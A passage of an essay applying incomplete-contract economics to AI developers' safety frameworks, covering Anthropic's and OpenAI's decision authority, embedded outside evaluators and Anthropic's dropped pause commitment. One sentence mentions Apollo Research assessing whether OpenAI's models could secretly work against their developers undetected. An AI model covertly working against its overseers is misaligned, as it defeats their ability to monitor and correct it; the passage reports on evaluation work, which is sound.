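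Suppose there are ten goods, nine ordinary and one special. Each ordinary good is worth exactly what it costs, and the costs run from 62 to 78 in steps of 2. The contract lets the buyer demand any good for 90. If the investment has succeeded, she can threaten to demand the good that costs 78. The seller would make 12 on it, and after they renegotiate he also gets half of the 80 they gain by switching to the special good, so he ends up with 52. If the investment has failed, the threat would no longer benefit her, so she takes the special good and he makes 30. Success is therefore worth 22 to him, hardly more than without a contract.

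Letting the seller choose the good works no better. After success he delivers the special good and makes 70. After failure he threatens to deliver the cheapest ordinary good and gets 48 through renegotiation, so success again earns him 22 more.

### Why a cleverer contract does not help

The parties could try something more elaborate, such as reporting what they have seen and letting the contract pick a good and a price from their reports. To see why this fails, let *m* be the average of a good's value and its cost. If the contract calls for a good at price *p*, and the parties then renegotiate and split the gain equally, the seller ends up with

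*p* − *m* + *G*/2,

where *G* is the gain from trading the special good.

Now put the ten goods in order of *m*. After success, the special good has an *m* of 60, and the list runs 60, 62, … 78. After failure, its *m* is 80, and the list runs 62, 64, … 80. So each state in which the investment succeeded has a matching state in which it failed and every good's *m* is exactly 2 higher. (The special good is first on the list in one state and last in the other. Every ordering is equally likely, so the matching covers all the states.)

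Suppose the seller reports the success state and the buyer reports the matching failure state. One of them is lying, but a court cannot tell which, so the contract must call for the same good at the same price in either case. If success is the truth, this outcome must give the seller at least as much as honest reports would. Otherwise the buyer would gain by lying, because renegotiation fixes the total and his loss is her gain. If failure is the truth, the outcome must give the seller no more than honest reports would, or he would lie. His honest payoffs in the two states therefore cannot differ by more than

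(*p* − *m* + 40) − (*p* − (*m* + 2) + 20) = 22.

The price and the choice of good both drop out, so the limit holds for every contract the parties could write. With *N* goods, the 2 becomes 20/*N*. If the seller chooses his chance of success *e* at a cost of 40*e*², the results are as follows.

| Number of goods | Most that success can earn the seller | Chance of success he chooses |
|---|---|---|
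| 1 | 40 | 50% |
| 10 | 22 | 27.5% |
| 100 | 20.2 | 25.25% |
| 1,000 | 20.02 | 25.03% |
| Any number, no contract | 20 | 25% |

The contract works perfectly when there is a single good, but with a thousand, the parties might as well not write one. This result depends on renegotiation. If the parties could rule it out, Maskin and Tirole's simple take-it-or-refuse contract would let the seller keep the whole cost saving however many goods there were.

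The model fits some parts of a safety framework better than others. There are many possible safeguards against a danger nobody has identified, and a framework that prescribed one of them would probably prescribe the wrong one. But a decision on whether to release an AI system has only two answers, both easy to describe, so the number of possibilities doesn't prevent a promise to stop. The model also treats every good as equally likely to be the special one. Drafters who expect misuse in biology or hacking know that some threats are more likely than others, and detailed clauses on those threats can be well worth writing, so the case against detail is strongest for the dangers they don't expect.

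### Events that no finite text captures

Segal's parties can describe everything and still gain little from doing so. Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli (2002) reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *Unforeseen Contingencies*. Despite the title, people in their model foresee the event and know its probability and consequences, but they cannot describe it.

The setting is a simple insurance problem. Two people want to share a risk, so money should pass between them when some event occurs. Each state of the world has infinitely many features, but a contract can mention only finitely many. Suppose the event has a probability of one in five. In the purest case, that probability is the same among all the states with feature A, among those with A and B, and among those with A, B and C. A clause that orders payment in any of these cases is wrong four times out of five, and a longer clause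 is no more accurate. The parties can therefore calculate exactly what insurance would be worth to them, but they cannot write a policy that provides it.

Under the standard rules of probability, a long enough list of features can approximate any such event as closely as the parties like. To get their result, Al-Najjar and his co-authors have to drop one of those rules, countable additivity, which lets people add up the probabilities of infinitely many separate cases. They later showed that any model of such events must do the same. A sceptic can fairly reply that real events are never quite this hard to describe, though a drafter would have little use for an approximation that needs a million clauses.

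Asking the parties afterwards, as Maskin and Tirole propose, is also difficult here. In an insurance dispute, one side wants to be paid and the other wants to keep its money, whether or not the event happened. Each side's preferences are nearly the same in both cases, so a mechanism that relies on differences in preferences has little to detect.

Anthropic has faced a mild form of the problem. It wants its threshold for automated research to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Its staff evidently know what worries them, but they revised the threshold's definition in April 2026 and again in July, when Anthropic conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

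### The reply from risk aversion

The limit of 22 depends on the total being fixed, so that whatever hurts one party helps the other. Maskin's mechanism avoids this limit by sending some fines to a third party, but a buyer and seller who can renegotiate would rather keep the money between them. Maskin and Tirole answer that if the parties dislike risk, they can replace the third party with a random fine.

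Suppose the buyer has 100 and values her wealth by its square root. A coin toss decides whether she receives 44 from the seller or pays him 36. This leaves her no better or worse off, because the average of √144 and √64 is 10, the same as √100. But the seller loses 4 on average and bears a risk he dislikes. A contract can therefore punish him for a false challenge without rewarding her for provoking one. The total is no longer fixed, so the limit no longer applies. Once the coin has landed, they have nothing to renegotiate, because money has only passed from one to the other.

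The reply works in theory, because Segal's parties and Hart and Moore's are indifferent to risk, and even a slight aversion to it undermines the conclusion that no contract can help. It is less convincing as practical advice. Both parties would prefer a settlement to the gamble, so the coin must land before they can agree on one. The stakes may also have to be enormous. The punishment works only because the parties dislike risk, so the less they dislike it, the more money they must stake on the toss. The buyer in the example cannot lose more than her 100. If she staked all of it against a gain of 300, the fine would still average only 100. Companies can stake more, but they too cannot lose more than they have.

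The argument for leaving decisions to a decision-maker therefore rests on practical conditions as well as on a theorem. A contract adds little when there are many possibilities, the parties cannot commit to it, and large gambles are ruled out. AI developers can mostly amend their frameworks alone, so they cannot easily commit to them, and none has agreed to anything like a random fine.

### Formal and real authority

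If the text cannot settle an unforeseen case, drafters can at least specify who will decide it. Hart and Moore wanted to give the theory of residual control rights a firmer foundation. In a safety framework, the equivalent of ownership is the power to decide what the company does in cases its commitments don't cover.

The organisation chart may not show who has that power. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager who knows little about a proposal will often approve whatever a better-informed subordinate recommends. A board that meets only occasionally may therefore have less real authority over an AI model than the staff who tested it. Outsiders with no right to decide can also have great influence if they know something the decision-makers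 need to know.

The table shows the formal position at the two companies.

| Decision | Who decides | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic's policy means in an unclear case | Responsible Scaling Officer | No required consultation |
| Whether an Anthropic Risk Report is adequate, and what to develop or release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal experts give feedback; the Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust hear afterwards |
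| The same decision, when it rests heavily on comparison with rivals' risk | The Board and the Trust must also approve | External reviewers, in some cases |
| Which safeguards OpenAI applies | OpenAI leadership | Safety Advisory Group recommends |
| Whether to delay a major OpenAI release | Leadership, or the Board's Safety and Security Committee | Safety Advisory Group advises leadership |

### Anthropic

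The Responsible Scaling Officer has the broadest power to fill gaps. The officer interprets the policy, approves development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts and receives many of the staff's reports of possible violations, though staff can take a report about the officer to a member of the Board. But the officer is an employee, and decides the largest questions jointly with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is responsible for the whole business.

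Both are supposed to serve more than the company's profits. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter. Its Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic also has investors and is seeking more. According to its *Announcements* page, on 10 November 2026 it began its roadshow, the presentations a company gives to attract buyers for its shares before listing on a stock exchange. A delayed model could cost investors a great deal, and the executives who would decide on the delay are the ones trying to persuade them to buy.

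Anthropic brings in other decision-makers when a developer might rely on one especially tempting argument. A developer may admit that its model is dangerous but argue that rival models make the world about as dangerous anyway. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. When it plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The Trust has the least to gain from a release because Anthropic chose members with no financial stake in the company when it set up the Trust in 2023. Anthropic also gave them the power to elect a growing share of the Board.

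However, the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the comparison with rivals played a major role. That is a question of interpretation, so it presumably falls to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The two executives could then decide whether they need anyone else's approval. They would have to do so fairly openly, because the Board and the Trust receive the report and could object, but only after the executives had approved it.

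The Trust can also ask for an external review of a Risk Report, and it approves the choice of reviewers. The reviewers only advise, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to reconsider a decision when they disagree with it. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It thought, for example, that a survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were imprecise.

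The power to interpret became important in November 2026, when it was no longer clear whether Anthropic had reached the doubled rate of AI progress specified in its threshold for automated research. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with AI accounting for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate and warned that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic had reported 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was higher because it included models the company had not yet released.

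*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold, based on METR's report and the text of the policy. Models beyond the threshold count as "highly capable", so Anthropic must obtain an external review of any Risk Report from which it has removed important information, and must delay development or deployment in certain circumstances that depend on its competitors. Cotra's reading is not binding, however. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said the company would publish its own assessment against the policy in the coming weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

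Discretion can also lead to caution. On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Three weeks earlier, the company had released two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's policy allows pauses in cases that its written commitments do not cover, which is the flexibility that supporters of this position want. But unless one of those commitments also applies, the executives who chose to pause can also decide when to resume.

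### OpenAI

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group, drawn from several parts of the company, probably has considerable influence in practice, since it sees the evidence first and leadership would need a reason to overrule it. But it has no formal power to stop anything, and its members work for the people they advise.

The Safety and Security Committee is supposed to provide the check, but it started out with little independence. When OpenAI (2024) created it in May 2024, the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member, and it could only make recommendations to the full Board. That September, OpenAI turned it into an oversight committee without Altman, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and said that it could, with the full Board, delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

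The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the organisation's nonprofit side, and oversees safety across the whole organisation, including the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC. Paul Christiano, who worked on evaluating AI models for the US government, is joining the committee and will be a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board. The people who can say no therefore represent a charitable foundation and its mission, while leadership runs a business.

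This looks better than Anthropic's arrangement in one respect, because the committee doesn't need to wait for executives to decide that a special clause applies. But the committee relies for information about a model on the leadership whose decisions it oversees, and they can't brief it on a danger that staff haven't recognised. Also, the power to delay, as OpenAI described it, applies to releases, but a new danger could appear earlier, while staff are training a model or using it inside the company.

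### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. At the end of the month, both companies and four others signed a White House document pledging, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) points out that such work has no uniform rules and that the companies hold most of the power.

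Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that it would pay directly and with which it already ran a joint business group. The choice was awkward because a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer it assesses.

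In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like that of its own risk assessment team. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* lists user data, legal material and details of model architecture as exceptions. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without permission, though Anthropic can require it to remove information in categories set in advance. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* adds that METR may describe these redactions publicly and is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier need approval before they publish.

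Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said the comparison works against the company, because banks get whole teams and six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. Bank examiners also work for an authority that can order the bank to change what it does, while METR can only report what it finds.

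METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's progress shows how much redaction matters. McCandlish described that project as separate from the embedded evaluators, but the difficulty is the same. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. The second reason is serious, because publishing ways to speed up progress could increase the risk METR is worried about. But readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust, which weakens the one form of influence it has.

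On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be left out, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

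Evaluators also depend on employees' willingness to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni also said that his former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties. If employees give only prepared answers, even an evaluator who works inside the company will not learn much about unforeseen dangers.

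### Discretion without a standard

The main objection to this approach is that naming a decision-maker doesn't settle what the decision should be. If the text contains no standard, no decision can violate it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the policy's flexibility makes trust its central principle, and that readers should treat it as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Even so, he counts among its most important parts the points where executives, the Board and the Trust can veto major advances in capability.

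Anthropic's audit arrangements illustrate the objection. About once a year, the company commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer can establish that the two required executives approved a Risk Report but has no mandate to judge whether approving it was sensible.

Defenders of discretion can answer that a precise standard would not have settled the unforeseen case either. Its drafters did not have that case in mind, so somebody would have had to stretch the standard or set it aside. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's defence of the 2026 rewrite, makes the related point that the company's earlier promises were easy to mistake for binding ones, although Anthropic could always revise them. On this view, it is better to be open about the judgement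 and require the company to explain it. Anthropic must explain in each Risk Report why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and at least 200 employees see the report without redactions.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks more detailed drafting would remove the need for judgement, but a weaker one to the worry about who does the judging. A duty to give reasons restrains people who care what their readers think, but less so when the decisive evidence is confidential. The case for discretion is therefore much stronger when the decision-maker gains nothing from going ahead. The Trust and OpenAI's committee come closest to this but see less of the evidence, while the executives see nearly all of it and have the most at stake.

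Embedded evaluators could narrow this gap if, besides reporting to the public, they sent unredacted reports directly to the body with the veto. Anthropic could also let the Trust decide when its own approval is needed, and neither change would require anyone to foresee the next danger.

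## Position three: keep fixed promises despite their gaps

Executives who can use their judgement in an unforeseen case can also use it to do what suits the company. People who hold the third position want to remove that freedom in advance by having the developer promise specific acts and restraints, such as not releasing a model until certain security controls are in place. They want the developer to keep these promises even when they fit the circumstances badly. They can accept that the drafters didn't foresee everything, because they think keeping a badly fitting promise does less damage than letting executives decide.

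### Contracts that only rule things out

In some economic models this belief is correct. Hart and Moore (2004), in *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, treat a contract as a list of outcomes. The parties agree to rule out anything not on the list, and later bargain freely over which listed outcome to choose. "No trade" is always on the list. A shorter list makes a tighter contract, and having no contract is equivalent to listing every outcome.

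Many promises in safety frameworks have this form. A developer that promises not to release a model without certain safeguards has ruled out one course of action. It can still release the model with the safeguards, keep it for internal use or abandon it.

In Hart and Moore's simplest example, a buyer needs an input that will be worth 20 to her. It will cost the seller either 10 or 16 to make, with equal probability. Both will see the cost, but no court can verify it. The buyer must first spend money on preparations, without which the input is worth nothing to her. A tight contract sets the price at 10, while a loose one allows any price from 10 to 16.

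Under the tight contract, they trade only when the cost is 10, because the seller would lose money at 16. Under the loose contract, they always trade. If the cost is 16, the price has to be 16. If the cost is 10, they settle on 15, which splits the gain equally.

| Gains before the cost of preparations | Tight contract | Loose contract |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's gain if the cost is 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Buyer's gain if the cost is 16 | 0 | 4 |
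| Buyer's average gain | 5 | 4.5 |
| Average gain for both together | 5 | 7 |

The loose contract creates more value and is the better choice if the preparations cost 4.5 or less. But if they cost 4.8, the buyer won't prepare under the loose contract, so neither party gains anything. She will prepare under the tight contract, although it prevents a worthwhile trade half the time. If the two parties trade repeatedly, they can do better by fixing the price for 60% of the trades and leaving it open for the rest, which gives her exactly 4.8 on average.

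A promise can be worth making even when some other choice is certain to turn out better. Hart and Moore imagine an impresario who hires a pianist for a concert a year away. By then, the best choice of music will be either Bach or Shostakovich. The better composer will be worth 20 to the impresario and cost the pianist 10 to play, and the other will be worth 14 and cost 8. Mozart will be worth 17 and cost 9 in either case, so he is never the best choice. If they agree on "any music at 12.5", they will choose the better composer and gain 10 between them, of which the impresario gets 7.5. If they agree on "Mozart at 9", they gain only 8, but the impresario gets all of it. An impresario who must first spend 7.8 on publicity will therefore go ahead with Mozart but not with an open programme. Offering "any music at 10" wouldn't solve this, because the pianist would earn nothing from playing the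 better composer and would hold out for something easier.

The compromise is less useful when one future is much more likely than the other. If there is a 90% chance that Bach will be the better choice, "Bach at 10" earns the impresario 9.4 on average. By the same reasoning, drafters who are fairly sure what the danger is should write their promise to address it. If they are unsure, they may do better with a crude rule, such as a minimum standard of security for every advanced model, even if it is too strict for some models and too lax for others.

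The impresario's counterparts are the people who rely on a developer's promise before they know how things will turn out. A government might put off legislating, or a rival company might spend heavily on security because it expects others to do the same. People will take such risks more readily if they know what the developer has ruled out.

The model can also help in choosing which terms to fix. Hart and Moore find it more important to limit the price than the music, because the two parties have opposite interests in the price but both gain from a good choice of music. Similarly, a developer and the public both want safeguards that work well and cost little, so a framework can leave the technical method fairly open. They are more likely to disagree about whether the developer should bear the cost of waiting until the safeguards are ready, so a firm promise is most useful on that question.

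The comparison is limited, however, because the pianist and the impresario can each refuse to go ahead, which gives both a say in what they choose from the list, while the public has no such veto over the release of a model. A developer can choose alone from whatever it leaves on its list, so the public has to rely more on the exclusions.

The model also assumes that the parties can commit not to renegotiate. Hart and Moore admit this is controversial, and they assumed the opposite in much of their earlier work, including their 1999 reply to Maskin and Tirole. Their defence is partly psychological. Suppose the pianist has agreed to play Bach for $15,000 and then offers to play Shostakovich for another $5,000. The impresario may refuse even if he would gain from the change, because paying would feel like giving in to extortion. He would be more willing to pay if Shostakovich were obviously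 harder work.

Hart and Moore therefore suggest treating renegotiation differently depending on whether circumstances have objectively changed. Developers could apply the same distinction to amendments of their frameworks, but they would need a strict definition of a change in circumstances, because a company in a competitive industry can nearly always point to something a rival has done.

### Contracts as reference points

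In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Hart and Moore (2008) gave a reason for fixed terms that applies even when nobody has to prepare in advance. They argue that a contract shapes what the parties feel entitled to. People don't expect outcomes that the contract excludes, but they may feel entitled to the best outcome it allows. If they get less, they feel cheated and respond by "shading", or doing the job less well than they could. A flexible contract lets the parties adapt, but it also allows more outcomes that they may feel entitled to, which can lead to more shading.

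Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) tested the theory on students in Zurich, in a paper also called *Contracts as Reference Points*. In each of 15 rounds, the experimenters put participants into new groups of two buyers and two sellers. Each buyer wanted one unit of a good and each seller could supply two, so the sellers had to compete. A unit had an 80% chance of costing the seller 20 and a 20% chance of costing 80. It was worth 140 to the buyer at normal quality and 100 at low quality. Low quality cost the seller 5 more than normal quality, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it. Anyone who didn't trade received 10.

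Each buyer chose between a rigid and a flexible contract. In a rigid contract, an auction between the sellers fixed the price, which was too low for trade if the cost turned out to be high. In a flexible contract, the auction set only a minimum price. Once the cost was known, the buyer chose a price between that minimum and 140, and had to pay at least 95 if the cost was high. The seller saw the price and then chose the quality.

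The actual results were quite different from what would happen if everyone cared only about money. In that case, the auction would push the price or the minimum down to 35, the lowest level allowed. Buyers would pay as little as possible and always receive normal quality. They would earn 93 on average with a flexible contract and 86 with a rigid one, so they would always choose flexibility.

| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
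|---|---|---|
| Average price when the cost was low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality when the cost was low | 94% | 75% |
| Normal quality when the cost was high | No trade | 70% |
| Buyer's average profit when the cost was low | 96.8 | 78.9 |
| Buyer's average profit when the cost was high | 10 | 29.7 |
| Buyer's average profit overall | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average profit overall | 18.1 | 27.2 |

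With flexible contracts, buyers paid more, received worse service, and earned lower profits overall, even though they could trade in every round. Buyers chose rigid contracts half the time, and the share rose from 38% in the first round to 56% in the last. In questionnaires, about half the buyers said they chose flexible contracts to avoid the risk of ending up with only 10.

Sellers shaded more under flexible contracts, even though those contracts paid them better. Resentment over entitlements explains this better than theories of fairness based on unequal payoffs, which can't easily account for it. A seller paid 40 under a rigid contract received what he had agreed to, but one paid 40 under a flexible contract knew that the buyer could have paid more. Buyers with flexible contracts had to pay at least 75 to get the same quality as under rigid contracts. Of the 68 sellers, 27 never shaded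 and 24 did so only under flexible contracts.

Fehr and colleagues warn that the ranking of the two contracts depends on the numbers they chose. On average, a rigid contract earned the buyer 17.9 more when the cost was low and 19.7 less when it was high. By a rough estimate, if people had behaved the same way whatever the odds, rigid contracts would have been better for buyers as long as the cost was low at least 52% of the time. A promise that fails completely in some cases can therefore be worth keeping even if those cases are fairly common. But the worst case in the experiment was a missed trade. In a safety framework, it could be a catastrophe that the promise doesn't cover, which could outweigh many years of good service.

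The experimenters also tried a middle course by lowering the maximum price in flexible contracts from 140 to 95. When the cost was high, this left the buyer only one available price, and the rate of normal quality rose from 70% to 95%, although sellers were paid slightly less. When the cost was low, the rate rose from 75% to 81%. Some flexibility may therefore do little harm if the range is narrow and people know its limits.

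### From buyers and sellers to the public

Fehr and colleagues found that competition mattered a great deal. In another set of sessions, they replaced the auction with a random draw from the prices it had produced, so the terms were the same but no market had set them. The share of rigid contracts with normal quality fell from 94% to 84%, only 6 percentage points above the share for flexible contracts when the cost was low. Rigid contracts were no longer clearly more profitable for buyers, who chose them just 28% of the time. In *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder reported a larger fall, to 67%, in a similar experiment where buyers already knew the price when they chose the contract.

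This matters for safety frameworks because no market sets their terms. The people affected have little reason to accept a developer's weak promise as fair just because it is precise. The experiments without competition are therefore the closer comparison, and they support fixed terms much less strongly.

Shading also needs an equivalent outside the laboratory. The public doesn't supply a developer with goods that it could make worse, but employees can leave or work with less enthusiasm, outside researchers can stop cooperating, and legislators can lose patience. They may well do so when they feel that the developer has used its discretion against them. The experiment makes this plausible, but it can't show how strong the effect would be, because it measured a small financial sacrifice by students who had just met over a computer network.

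No one in the main experiment broke a promise either, because the software enforced every fixed price. A real developer can go back on its promise. In a later paper, *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder report that the central mechanism still operates when the parties can renegotiate. If people do treat a framework as a reference point, a firm promise carries its own risk, because readers who felt entitled to a pause will resent losing it more than readers who never expected one.

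The same theory can also be an argument for writing less. *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* (Klein, 2013) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka and Oliver Hart on why parties leave out circumstances they could easily describe. A clause for one event leaves less to argue about if that event happens, but it also gives the parties something to compare other events with, which can make those harder to settle. For example, a developer with a detailed rule for biological weapons might resist doing more about an unlisted danger than that rule would require, while its critics insist on at least as much. If the parties already roughly agree on what is reasonable, they may be better off leaving the clause out. Developers and their critics usually don't agree on that, so this argument is weaker for vague frameworks than for vague contracts between friendly firms.

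### What silence should mean

A developer that keeps all its promises will still face cases they don't cover. A company can treat those cases as permitted, but drafters could instead write a rule that prohibits them.

In contract law, a default is a rule that fills a gap in a contract. Courts often choose the term that most parties would have wanted. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner (1989) argued that courts should sometimes choose a term that one of the parties would not have wanted, so that this party has a reason to raise the matter before signing. They called this a penalty default, and it works best against the party better placed to fill the gap.

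In the 1854 English case *Hadley v Baxendale*, a mill stood idle for longer than expected because a carrier was late in delivering its broken crankshaft to the engineers who would make a new one. The court refused to award the mill's owners their lost profits because the carrier could not have been expected to know that the mill would stand idle. This rule gives customers with a lot at stake a reason to tell the carrier in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

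A developer is usually better placed than its framework's readers to know what its models can do, so a penalty default would require it to stop when the framework doesn't cover a situation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model has a capability the framework doesn't list, with a 2% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. Delaying the release until safeguards remove the risk would cost the company $0.4 billion. If the model did cause harm, the company would bear a tenth of it.

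| Expected cost | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| To society as a whole | $1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| To the developer | $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion |

Society would be better off if the company waited, but the company would rather release the model, and it will if silence means "go". If silence means "stop", the company has to wait, which saves society $0.6 billion on average. The risk here is 2%, but the same conflict arises at any risk between 0.8%, above which waiting is better for society, and 8%, above which the company would choose to wait.

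However, always stopping could be very wasteful. Suppose that only some unlisted capabilities are as dangerous as this one and the rest are harmless. Each stop would cost $0.4 billion, so always stopping would be better than never stopping only if more than 40% of them were dangerous. Most new AI capabilities are probably far less dangerous than this one.

The case for a penalty default is stronger if the company can earn permission to go ahead. Suppose tests costing $0.05 billion would show whether the capability is dangerous. If the company may release the model when its commitment doesn't mention the capability, it has no reason to pay for the tests, because it would release the model whatever the results. If it must stop instead, it will usually want to pay, since a good result would save it the $0.4 billion cost of waiting. If more than about one in twelve unlisted capabilities is dangerous,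 testing them all and waiting only for the dangerous ones is better for society than never stopping.

This depends on someone other than the company judging the results. If the company could escape the default by adding a sentence to its own framework, it would have no reason to do the tests properly. The drafters would also have to define what counts as a new capability, because every model can do something the previous one couldn't, and a rule that stopped the company each time would soon lose support.

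A penalty default also helps less with dangers nobody has foreseen than with dangers the company knows about but hasn't disclosed. In the legal examples, one party already has the information, and the rule gives that party a reason to share it. If nobody has noticed a capability, the company has nothing to share. The rule can still give the company a reason to look, but only if someone else might find the capability first and ask why the framework doesn't mention it.

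### Whether Anthropic should have kept its pause commitment

In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the development of more powerful models, or delaying their release, whenever it could not keep up with its safety procedures. Critics thought Anthropic should not have dropped that commitment in February 2026. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund set out the main objections in their analysis for GovAI, although they eventually came to a fairly favourable view of the new policy.

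One objection is that the promise discouraged Anthropic from releasing a model without adequate safeguards, because the company would have faced public scrutiny for breaking its word, and perhaps action by regulators. Under the new policy, it can state in a published report that the risk is unacceptably high and explain why it is releasing the model anyway. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would provoke the same reaction.

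A pause would also have been a more convincing warning about the dangers of AI than the statements companies often make, because Anthropic would have given up revenue. Williams and Freund think this could have prompted governments and rivals to deal with the collective action problem that Anthropic cites as its reason for not pausing. The original promise also gave Anthropic's own staff an incentive to solve safety problems. When the company introduced its policy, it argued that the prospect of a pause would encourage this work, because solving the problems would allow it to build the next model.

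Critics also complained about how Anthropic had presented the promise. Many readers thought it was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them. Those readers now have less reason to trust the commitments that replaced it.

Defenders of the change can point out that the promise was never unconditional. The first version of the policy had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer likely to cause a global catastrophe unless stopped. The second version widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. That situation is common in a competitive industry, so Anthropic had arguably given up much of the promise well before 2026.

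According to researchers at GovAI, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, in which case it would fall behind and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and introduce other measures. The researchers prefer the last option because they think being honest about constraints is better than leaving commitments in place that the company won't follow. They had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause.

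This is a strong reply to anyone who wanted Anthropic to keep the old text and hope for the best. People who rely on a promise that the company will not keep may neglect other protections, such as legislation. They are in the position of Hart and Moore's impresario, who pays for publicity for a pianist who doesn't turn up.

But the reply assumes that the promise would have failed, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic paused releases in November 2026 although no promise of this kind required it to, which makes a pause look less unrealistic than it did in the spring. That pause did not cover development, though, and the company chose the timing itself. Keeping a promise when a rival is about to overtake the company would be much harder.

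An uncertain promise can also be useful. If a company has only a one in three chance of keeping its word, readers are better off knowing the odds than assuming it will. The promise could still help, because the embarrassment of breaking it might change some of the company's decisions. Anthropic could have corrected the false impression without dropping the commitment. But a promise loses some of its force once the company making it admits it might be broken.

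The incentive to understate risk is a more serious problem for supporters of fixed promises. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Any promise that triggers burdensome requirements creates the same temptation, and so would a rule that the company must stop whenever its promises don't cover a situation. Dropping the promise removes the temptation, but so would letting an outsider decide when a model has reached the threshold.

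Anthropic could also have made smaller promises it could keep. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or a requirement that the board approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. These promises would not stop a dangerous model on their own, but they would require relatively little of the company, and outsiders could check them more easily than a judgement about acceptable risk. The company would also have less excuse to abandon them because of rivals' behaviour.

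The new policy contains some fixed promises. For example, Anthropic commits to maintaining at least its current protections for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Yet Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not meet even these commitments. Anthropic could settle this now, without predicting any new danger, by promising to withhold such models until the protections are back in place.

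## Position four: write the text to expect surprises

A promise to withhold a model until known protections are back in place doesn't cover a danger that nobody has listed. Supporters of the fourth position think drafters can prepare for such dangers. Drafters usually know that their list is incomplete, even if they can't say what is missing, and they can write duties that account for this. For example, they might require staff to keep looking for new dangers, or require the company to reopen the text after a surprise.

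### Giving the unknown a probability

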